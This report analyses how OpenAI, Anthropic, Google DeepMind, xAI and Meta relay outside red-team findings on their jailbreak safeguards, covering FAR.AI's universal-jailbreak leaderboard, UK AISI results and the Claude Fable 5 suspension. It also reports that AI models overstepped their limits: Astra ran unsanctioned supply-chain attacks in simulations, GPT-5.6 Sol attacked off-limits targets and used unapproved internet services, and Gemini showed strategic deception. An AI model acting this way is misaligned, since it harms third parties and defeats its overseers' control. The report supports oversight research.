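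Before the release, OpenAI said it was committed to working with governments and safety institutes so that models like Astra would be deployed responsibly. *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, refers to "internal and external red-teaming" of the safeguards without naming a tester. In the overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". Neither *Path to Astra* nor the overview mentions UK AISI or CAISI, or gives an outside tester's count, time or success rate.

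The main published figure comes from OpenAI's own tests. On its cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is probably a large, real improvement in the model's own refusals. OpenAI explained in the card that it had built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which would make any new model look better by comparison. To avoid testing Astra only on familiar attacks, it took half the prompts from an attacking system not used in Astra's training.

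A refusal rate also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. But real attempts aren't independent, and Astra's classifiers would still have to let the answer through. OpenAI recognises this problem, and in another test it counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt in a series. OpenAI reported that Astra also did better than earlier models on that test.

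OpenAI also said it had run regression tests, which check whether old attacks still work on a new system, to make sure that "all jailbreaks found from our previous testing periods remain covered". Taken literally, this includes the jailbreaks UK AISI reported on GPT-5.6, and it is the closest OpenAI came in these two documents to saying what happened to them. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they don't address the institute's prediction about similar jailbreaks that nobody had found yet.

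OpenAI named several other outside testers in the card, but their work did not directly test the misuse safeguards. Irregular, a security company, measured Astra's offensive skill. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on one test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested resistance to prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio came closest to testing the misuse safeguards. It examined two versions of Astra with safeguards in place and looked at the model's refusals, but OpenAI reported only capability scores in its summary of that work.

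#### Jailbreak tests and trusted accounts

Jailbreak tests cover a shrinking part of OpenAI's cyber defences, because the company increasingly relies on checking who the user is. Under the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates that a flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, the settings for approved defenders, it completed 92%. The ordinary safeguards therefore stop nearly all plain requests of this kind, though jailbreaks are much harder to stop. An attacker who took over an approved account could get most such requests completed. OpenAI includes stolen trusted identities among the threats it considers, but a red team that attacks only the classifiers wouldn't test for them.

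#### Astra's own conduct

In its Astra documents, OpenAI uses "safeguards" for protections against both malicious users and harmful actions the model takes without being asked. OpenAI tries to catch those actions with a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can pause its work. A test for unrequested harmful actions doesn't show whether a jailbreak would succeed.

UK AISI's post of 28 September, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had reported a seemingly opposite result from its own simulation, designed after an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In that simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Both results may be correct because the simulations differed, but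 the disagreement is a good reason to distrust broad statements about how well Astra behaves. Neither result shows how long an expert would need to get Astra to help with a cyberattack.

The same caution applies to an earlier case. OpenAI said that during one of UK AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used outside internet services in ways the institute had not approved. Sol was trying to finish the exercise, and nobody had jailbroken it.

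None of the posts UK AISI had listed by 17 November has a title about Astra's defences against misuse. The institute may have tested them and reported privately, or that summer's pauses in outside testing may have hindered its work. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by then, so it is even less likely to provide a public account. OpenAI kept adding models, and by 24 November the index on its *Deployment safety* site listed a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. UK AISI had published no post under either name by 17 November.

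## Evidence published outside the developers' documents

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are long outdated, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. UK AISI still reports on named models, but mostly on what they can do and how they behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. Its findings about safeguards usually reach the public as trends across unnamed models, or through the developers.

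UK AISI lists 14 posts by its red team between February 2025 and November 2026. Only two name commercial models in the title or summary, and both are about the models' own conduct. The others deal with subjects such as how to evaluate safeguards and how to adapt the disclosure rules of ordinary computer security. The post on GPT-5.5, which isn't on that list, is the clearest exception because it reported a jailbreak of a named product. The institute is probably reluctant to publish many results like that because it depends on developers' goodwill.

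### Every system broken, none named

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the fullest government account of how well safeguards hold up. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested, but it didn't say how many systems that was.

The report's best-known figure, which Davies, the head of the red team, also used, is the increase in the time experts needed to find a working attack. It rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart, which the institute called a roughly 40-fold difference. The ten-minute attack was already public, while the later system required a new one. Both attacks concerned biological misuse and worked about equally well once found. The institute expected a novice to take far longer than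 its experts.

The British government presented this result more broadly than the evidence allows. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose "between model generations" and calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the institute named neither the systems nor their developers, and it didn't say that one company had made both. In Davies's figures, the time differs about tenfold between companies at any given moment. If the two systems came from different companies, part of the 40-fold difference may reflect differences between those companies rather than progress over six months.

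The ten-minute figure is also low partly because someone else had already found the attack. It is a fair measure of the danger, since real attackers can use public attacks too, but it probably understates how hard the earlier system was to break from scratch.

The gap within a single product can be nearly as wide. Davies compared types of harm on only one model, where biological misuse took his team about 30 times as long as other harms. The institute also reported that coverage can be uneven within one category of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer's good results on one set of biological questions may therefore be a poor guide to its results on others.

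#### What an anonymous result can check

Anonymous figures can contradict a general claim, such as that modern safeguards are robust against experts, but they are much less useful for checking a particular system card. Two developers, one whose product took seven hours to break and one whose product took ten minutes, can both cite the report as evidence that safeguards are improving.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that UK AISI had found one jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's defences, but OpenAI didn't call it universal. UK AISI had already tested GPT-5's safeguards when it wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks for "every single system". Unless it left GPT-5 out of that count, it had found one for at least some version of GPT-5's safeguards.

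In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that the few highly effective universal jailbreaks found so far had all appeared to make the model less capable. Seven months later, UK AISI wrote in its report that its universal jailbreaks reliably extracted prohibited information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It had tested Anthropic's classifiers, so its statement presumably applies to them. If so, Anthropic's argument no longer held by December. However, the institute published no accuracy scores, and it warned that the measure in its ten-minute and seven-hour comparison shows only whether a model complied. A compliant answer can still be wrong or useless to a novice.

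Despite these findings, the institute argued that safeguards still have value because they can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. On that view, the number of hours an attack takes matters even if the attack eventually succeeds.

In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against what it called the best-defended systems. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak of its newer classifiers. UK AISI did not name the systems in its summary.

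### The same attacks on rival models

Until July 2026, companies were hard to compare because each had tested its own products with its own questions and pass marks. FAR.AI, the research organisation that had tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI, then published a leaderboard that used the same set of attacks on several companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which FAR.AI ran in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July on products already on sale.

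The testers used the developers' public APIs and had no grey-box access. They ran 1,500 attacks, all built from a library of techniques that mostly came from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. Each attack was fixed in advance, so the testers didn't adjust it in response to what a model did.

The prohibited requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team then tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

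| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

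The totals are 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok, although the expert had not designed them for any particular model. These results are consistent with UK AISI's remark, seven months earlier, that basic and widely accessible jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, which the institute did not name.

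FAR.AI also tested some older models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, which suggests that the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI were not limited to one release. In the expert set, it found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI had apparently improved its biology safeguards. The number of universal jailbreaks in the other domains stayed about the same or rose.

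#### What no successes in 1,000 attempts means

None of the 1,000 random attacks FAR.AI tested on GPT-5.6 Sol was a universal jailbreak. If 0.3% of all the random attacks it could have assembled were universal jailbreaks, the chance of 1,000 failures would be about 5% (0.997^1000). The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.3%. The observed rates for Grok and Gemini were 6.3% and 1.8%.

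That is a real difference between products, but Timm and colleagues estimated that the library allows more than 100 million different attacks. If their sample represented all of these evenly, the 0.3% limit would be compatible with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, made entirely from techniques FAR.AI already had. The limit applies only to attacks that the same process would generate, so other kinds of attack could succeed more often.

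The 500 expert-guided attacks don't establish a similar limit, because they weren't a random sample. Their failure shows that one skilled person's best guesses, made without seeing how these models responded, did not work.

The grading makes "none found" somewhat weaker still. FAR.AI used a language model to decide whether each answer was harmful enough to count. Its staff checked 600 cases by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the graders missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of the requests to score 75%. The misses were probably not spread so evenly, but FAR.AI's definition was stricter in practice than it looks. The true numbers for Grok and Gemini are probably higher than the published ones.

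The cost estimates need more caution than the counts. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI emphasised that the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold. The estimates range from $58 to $14,000, a gap of about 240-fold, but the success rates (6.3% against 0.3%) support only a gap of at least 21-fold. The rest presumably comes from other parts of the calculation, such as the price of running each attack on each model. A model that is expensive to run would then look safer than a cheaper one with identical safeguards. The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

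#### Why UK AISI could break GPT-5.6

UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. FAR.AI failed 1,500 times on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two groups' tests were very different, so their results do not contradict each other.

The institute's experts focused on one company's product and could see the classifiers' labels as they worked, so they could learn from each failure. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues wrote that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. FAR.AI's test was therefore least informative about the models that performed best.

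Timing and scope may also matter. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its general release on 9 July, and by then OpenAI had worked on the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. FAR.AI scored text answers to single requests, with at most a few scripted follow-ups, while some of the institute's jailbreaks let the model complete long cyber tasks with software tools.

The results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted common attacks that anyone could assemble from public material, but that specialists with time and inside information could still break its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were its most robust yet is compatible with both results. The leaderboard gives the claim some outside support, but only for the common attacks.

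FAR.AI isn't a complete outsider either. It tests unreleased models for many developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had let it attack earlier safeguards. Those companies may have done well partly because they had already fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI tends to find. Such fixes would still improve security, but they would make this test easier for the two companies than one by a group whose methods they had never seen. Commercial favouritism seems a less likely explanation, because every model faced the same attacks and FAR.AI offers an unredacted version of the report to governments and established security researchers.

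The leaderboard is most informative about the companies at the bottom. One reliable universal jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard has a serious gap, and FAR.AI found hundreds. Its staff did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone carry out an attack. They replied that recent research had found little loss of capability in jailbroken frontier models, and that the differences between companies were too large for such checks to change the ranking. This is a convincing defense of the ranking, but it does not establish how much danger each jailbreak poses.

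### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most consequential outside finding of 2026 came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber requests, and had given selected partners a less restricted version, Mythos 5. On 12 June the US government prohibited foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

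The government's reasons were unclear at first. Anthropic said that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", in a statement that Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his blog.

Anthropic gave its explanation on 30 June, the day the government lifted the restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

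0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* attributes the suspension to a different jailbreak from the one in Anthropic's account, which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had publicised days earlier. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty, wrote while the model was still unavailable, so presumably before Anthropic had mentioned Amazon. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak, which agrees with Anthropic's account but may simply rely on it. Anthropic's account is more credible than 0DIN's because Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the response, though it also had a strong interest in describing the jailbreak as minor.

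#### Whether the jailbreak was serious

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special about Fable 5. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The company also said that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, the Amazon researchers got the model to do routine defensive work within that margin, but did not elicit the dangerous behaviour the classifiers are meant to stop.

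This is a reasonable defence of the outputs in Amazon's report. If a weaker model that anyone can use will write the same code, an attacker gains little by getting it from Fable 5. But the comparison covers only what the researchers obtained, not what the same technique could have extracted if someone had pushed it further, which matters more. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which could mean that it tried to get more and failed, or only that no such capability appears in the report. Anthropic also decides where the safety margin ends and real harm begins.

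The company responded with a new classifier, which it said blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It didn't report the number of attempts or how well the classifier works against variants of the technique.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is better evidence than Anthropic's opinion alone, since a government body examined the system after the change. But Anthropic didn't say how long CAISI had tested, what it found, or whether it had retried Amazon's technique. Oddly, the judgement also covers the old safeguards, which the government had considered too weak 18 days earlier. CAISI may have reached its view only after the suspension, or other officials may have overruled it or never consulted it.

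#### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic had warned at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The warning was accurate, but it applied equally to jailbreaks of any severity, so the government and customers could learn nothing from it about this weakness. Nothing in the June account suggests that Anthropic knew of Amazon's technique before release.

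The episode therefore shows that external red-teaming before a launch, which Anthropic had reported for Fable 5, can miss something that other experts find soon afterwards. It doesn't show that Anthropic had concealed a finding. Whether it undermines Anthropic's claim that the classifiers were effective depends on what the classifiers needed to achieve. The claim may still hold despite Amazon's report if they only had to stop uniquely dangerous help, but they failed if they had to stop everything Anthropic had configured them to block.

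FAR.AI's test can't settle this, because FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 two weeks after Anthropic had installed the new classifier. The result is consistent with Anthropic's statement of 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but the test didn't cover the safeguards in place on 9 June.

#### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it drafted a scale with four criteria:

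- how much the jailbreak adds to what other available tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first criterion. A shared scale would make outside reports easier to compare with developers' claims, particularly if testers published their scores. It would be less useful if the developer did all the scoring, since each criterion leaves room for judgement. Someone who thought Amazon's technique would work on harder targets could give it a higher score based on the same facts.

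### Other jailbreaks reported after release

Pliny's claim that he bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to obtain harmful cyber and chemistry content is an example of the weakest kind of outside evidence. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. A few published outputs can show that a model answered a request it should have refused, but they rarely show whether the method works on other requests or whether the answers are correct. A responsible researcher can't publish enough detail to prove either.

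0DIN offered more systematic evidence by testing known attacks against successive Claude models. It reported 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The trend supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than its predecessors. But the suspension cut short the tests of Fable 5, so some of the drop may reflect less testing, and 0DIN called 11 a minimum. 0DIN also promotes its own scanning product as a way to find such weaknesses, which gives it a reason to stress that no model is safe.

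The number of jailbreaks a tester reports depends heavily on what it counts as one. 0DIN found 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, while FAR.AI found no universal ones. Both can be right if 0DIN counted attacks that worked on only a few requests. For the same reason, 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 don't contradict Anthropic's statement that no universal jailbreak was known.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

Less is publicly known about jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol after its launch. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote on 3 August that the most recent universal jailbreak of a leading model had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, so both are well placed to know. But they didn't say who had found the jailbreak,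 how long it took to find, or whether OpenAI had fixed it. They may have meant a new jailbreak or one that UK AISI had reported before the launch.

If the August finding was new, it confirmed what OpenAI had already published. In the July system card, OpenAI reported that the institute expected more testing to uncover similar jailbreaks, so a customer who read that passage had no reason to be surprised in August. This warning was more useful than Anthropic's at the launch of Fable 5, because it concerned a specific set of safeguards and came from testers who had just broken them. It didn't identify the particular weakness, and probably couldn't have for safety reasons.

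The July card also gives outsiders a way to judge later jailbreaks. A jailbreak that took weeks to find without special access would be evidence that OpenAI had met its aim of making attacks slow and expensive, while one found in an afternoon using the ordinary product would count strongly against that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's sentence gives neither the time taken nor the access used, so it can show only that the safeguards were not perfect, and OpenAI had never claimed they were.

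### Why so little reaches the public

The lack of published jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model is secure, because researchers often have nowhere to report what they find or may not discuss it afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws.

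Barton-Cooper said that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of the model giving instructions for a chemical weapon, with the dangerous details removed. He said he received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's account of one report, and the company may have acted on it without telling him. But when FAR.AI tested the company's newer model nine months later, it still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

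Google argued that bounty programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because the fixes take long-term work by several kinds of specialist. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They also disputed Google's claim about fixes, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

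Where a reporting channel does exist, people who use it often have to keep their findings secret. OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" with a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's bounty has similar terms. A participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on another company's model may not be free to tell that company. Developers can reasonably insist on secrecy while an attack still works, but secrecy is harder to justify once they have fixed the flaw.

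Gleave's experience was mixed, even though FAR.AI has better access than most researchers. Developers listened, but they disputed how serious the findings were, set their own timetables for fixes and did not guarantee to act. He and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them and publish statistics on how quickly developers fix the problems. FAR.AI might gain work from it, but the statistics would track individual jailbreaks of named products from report to repair, which neither the institutes' anonymous figures nor the leaderboard can do.

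Anthropic has partly done this for cyber misuse. After the suspension, it opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no non-disclosure agreement. It does not pay participants, but they may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anyone who finds a biological jailbreak must still use the confidential bounty. Over time, outsiders should therefore learn much more about how Fable 5's cyber safeguards fail than about how its biological safeguards do, and a shortage of public reports about biological jailbreaks will not mean that those safeguards are stronger.

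## How faithfully developers' documents relay the findings

A developer relays an outside finding faithfully when its readers end up with roughly the tester's view of the safeguards. Outsiders can rarely check this directly, because most testers' reports are private. But they can check whether the developer supplied eight things a reader would need:

- the tester's name, so that others can ask the tester whether the account is right
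- the access the tester had, which could be anything from an ordinary account to live classifier labels
- the effort, preferably in hours
- how widely the attack worked, whether on one question, a whole domain or long tasks with software tools
- the version of the model and safeguards that the tester attacked
- the state of the fix and who confirmed it
- the tester's own judgement of the safeguards
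- a mention in the summary, for people who read nothing else.

These checks measure reporting rather than security, so a developer that fully describes a serious jailbreak does better on them than one that says nothing about a secure system.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about outside tests for the checks to reveal differences between their documents. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have published much less.

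### Google DeepMind

In August 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties. OpenAI had been in much the same position with ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), red teams continually test Deep Think's safeguards, including against universal jailbreaks, and Google DeepMind uses their feedback to make improvements.

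Google didn't say whether any of these red teams came from outside the company, whether they had found a universal jailbreak, or what it had changed as a result. An internal council reviewed a safety case based partly on red-teaming results before the launch, but the card doesn't include those results, whereas OpenAI had at least given a number.

Google DeepMind wrote more about outside tests of what the model could do. Seven outside experts joined eight of its own to estimate how much the model would help an attacker. "Specialist independent groups", which Google did not name, ran further tests using their own methods. Google ran its own capability evaluations without the new safeguards, so the results provide no evidence about them.

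The next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, depended less on safeguards because Google concluded that it had not reached any of the company's thresholds for severe risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes several outside tests, again by unnamed "third party evaluator(s)", and most measured the model's capabilities or its own conduct. In the test that came closest to testing safeguards, outsiders sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. Google didn't give the rate, and the test provides little evidence about whether an expert could get help with a pathogen or a cyberattack.

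Google wrote in the report that it had considered whether the outside evaluations revealed deficiencies in its processes for assessing and mitigating risk, and "noted that they confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". This is Google's reading of what the results show about its processes, and Google didn't say that any tester had drawn that conclusion. The sentence is easy to misread as saying that outsiders had tried to break the safeguards and failed.

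Google DeepMind did report some unwelcome results. It said outside evaluators had found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and then explained why its own experts thought severe harm very unlikely. It also said one group had rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate" on a four-point scale. If outsiders also tested the safeguards, the company could easily have reported that just as directly.

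The testers' anonymity seems unnecessary. In December 2025, the month after the report, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. It didn't say who had done which test. A commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog called the scant information about the external testing disappointing and questioned why Google had not named the institutions. The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, similarly noted that Google mentioned outside participants in red-teaming the Gemini app but didn't name them.

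Google was also slow to confirm that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against the company's practices, the model card Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025 didn't mention external testing, and an update on 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that lawmakers later complained about the lack of detail and about Google's refusal to say whether government agencies had taken part. Google then told the magazine that UK AISI and other outside testers check its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

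That confirmation came on 29 August, more than four months after the first card. It is unclear from the quoted statement whether UK AISI tried to break the safeguards or only measured capabilities.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to the company's safety reports for the "full results" of its evaluations. For the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro, those reports mostly contain a few sentences of summary in Google's words.

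### xAI and Meta

xAI says in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that it gave outside evaluators an early version of the model for "red-teaming of the refusal boundary", with a focus on catastrophic risk. But it didn't name the evaluators or say how long they worked, what they found or whether it made any changes as a result. The results that follow in the card are from xAI's own tests. With jailbreaks added to the user's message, the model answered 1% of harmful requests as a single agent and 2% when several agents worked together.

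xAI was fairly open about weaknesses it had found itself. It reported that the model complied with 30% of requests on a test of malicious tasks, and that it had become more vulnerable to operators' instructions that encourage misuse. The low jailbreak rates came from a fixed internal set of single-message templates, so they are a poor substitute for the missing outside results. In July, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the newer Grok 4.5. That was a different model and a harder test, but it suggests how much a company's own templates can miss.

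When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it couldn't rule out that the model without safeguards was "high risk" in the chemical and biological domain and in cybersecurity, but argued that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In the summary of its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta says the model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor and that third-party red-teaming "further confirms this conclusion".

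The report's table of contents lists only FORTRESS under that heading, though the phrase suggests a team of people who spent days or weeks attacking Meta's defences. FORTRESS is a standard test, and Meta also used it to score other companies' models. Muse Spark 1.1 had a risk score of 12.3, compared with 16.3 for GPT-5.5 and 18.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 (lower is better). The comparison is useful, but the test can't measure how long an expert would need to get past the complete set of safeguards. Gray Swan's red-teaming, listed separately, concerned prompt injection.

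When Meta announced its safety reports, it promised to share "where our evaluations fell short, and how we closed those gaps". Sharing this would come close to satisfying the checks on effort, fixes and the tester's judgement, although Meta was describing its own evaluations. The summary of the Muse Spark 1.1 report contains no outside finding that led to a change in the safeguards.

### The documents compared

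In the table, "Yes" means that the developer gave the information clearly, "Part" means that it did so vaguely or incompletely, and "No" means that the information is absent. A dash in the last column means that there was no specific outside finding to put in a summary. Where a document covers several testers, the row rates what the developer wrote about the government institutes. Some ratings are debatable, particularly where the choice was between "Part" and either "Yes" or "No".

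| Document | Name | Access | Effort | Reach | Version | Fix | Judgement | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent card, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part | Part | No | No |
| OpenAI, post on the institutes, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card, April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | No | No |
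| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 preview card, June 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Part | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card (overview), September 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Part | No | – |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards report, May 2025 | No | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | No | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 card, May 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | – |
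| Anthropic, post on the institutes, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part | Part | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | – |
| Anthropic, post on its new classifiers, January 2026 | No | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, post on restoring Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Deep Think card, August 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | – |
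| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 | No | No | Part | No | Part | No | Part | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | No | No | No | No | Part | No | No | – |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 report (summary), July 2026 | Part | No | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes |

The Opus 4 card does name both institutes, but not as testers of the safeguards.

No document is rated "Yes" for the fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card and Anthropic's post on Fable 5 come closest, because both at least state whether a government institute had checked the new safeguards.

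OpenAI and Anthropic reported the government tests most fully in separate posts, published weeks or months after the products launched. Their launch documents include less about the tests, although customers decide at launch whether to rely on a product. Both companies' launch documents also vary a good deal. OpenAI's July 2026 card included UK AISI's forecast of further jailbreaks, but its overview of a more dangerous model two months later named no outside testers and included none of their results.

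The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index ranks the developers slightly differently. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a D-. Google does relatively better there than in the table, probably because the index grades risk assessment as a whole, while the table covers only how developers report outside tests of safeguards.

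### Omission, ambiguity, placement and contradiction

Omission is by far the most common fault in developers' documents, and it can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. The missing information is usually how many hours the testers worked or whether there was a retest, and sometimes it is the result itself. An omission misleads most when the developer has used the test to reassure readers. xAI mentioned outside red-teaming without giving any result, which invited readers to assume that the result was good. Anthropic did something similar when it listed "ASL-3 safeguards" among the areas the institutes had tested on Opus 4.5.

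Ambiguity is also common, and it tends to favour the developer. OpenAI's "has worked to reproduce and mitigate", Anthropic's "available" remediations and Google's sentence about its current approach all sound more reassuring than they are. This doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. Engineers may write cautiously because they are unsure, and several departments may edit a card before publication. Some ambiguity, such as the unclear "they" in the ChatGPT agent card, doesn't obviously help the developer.

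The clearest cases of favourable placement are OpenAI's. In both the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards, OpenAI praised its safeguards at the front and disclosed UK AISI's jailbreaks near the end, on page 77 of 80 for GPT-5.6. It also put the number of GPU hours at the front, though a government institute's success in every round of testing was surely more important to readers. Meta's third-party red-teaming had a favourable result, and Meta put it in its summary.

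The published documents show no clear case of a developer's account contradicting a tester's. The closest case is The Decoder's different wording about the faulty configuration of GPT-5.5, which is probably a loose paraphrase. Later evidence has weakened some developers' claims, but this does not mean that those claims contradicted what the testers reported at the time.

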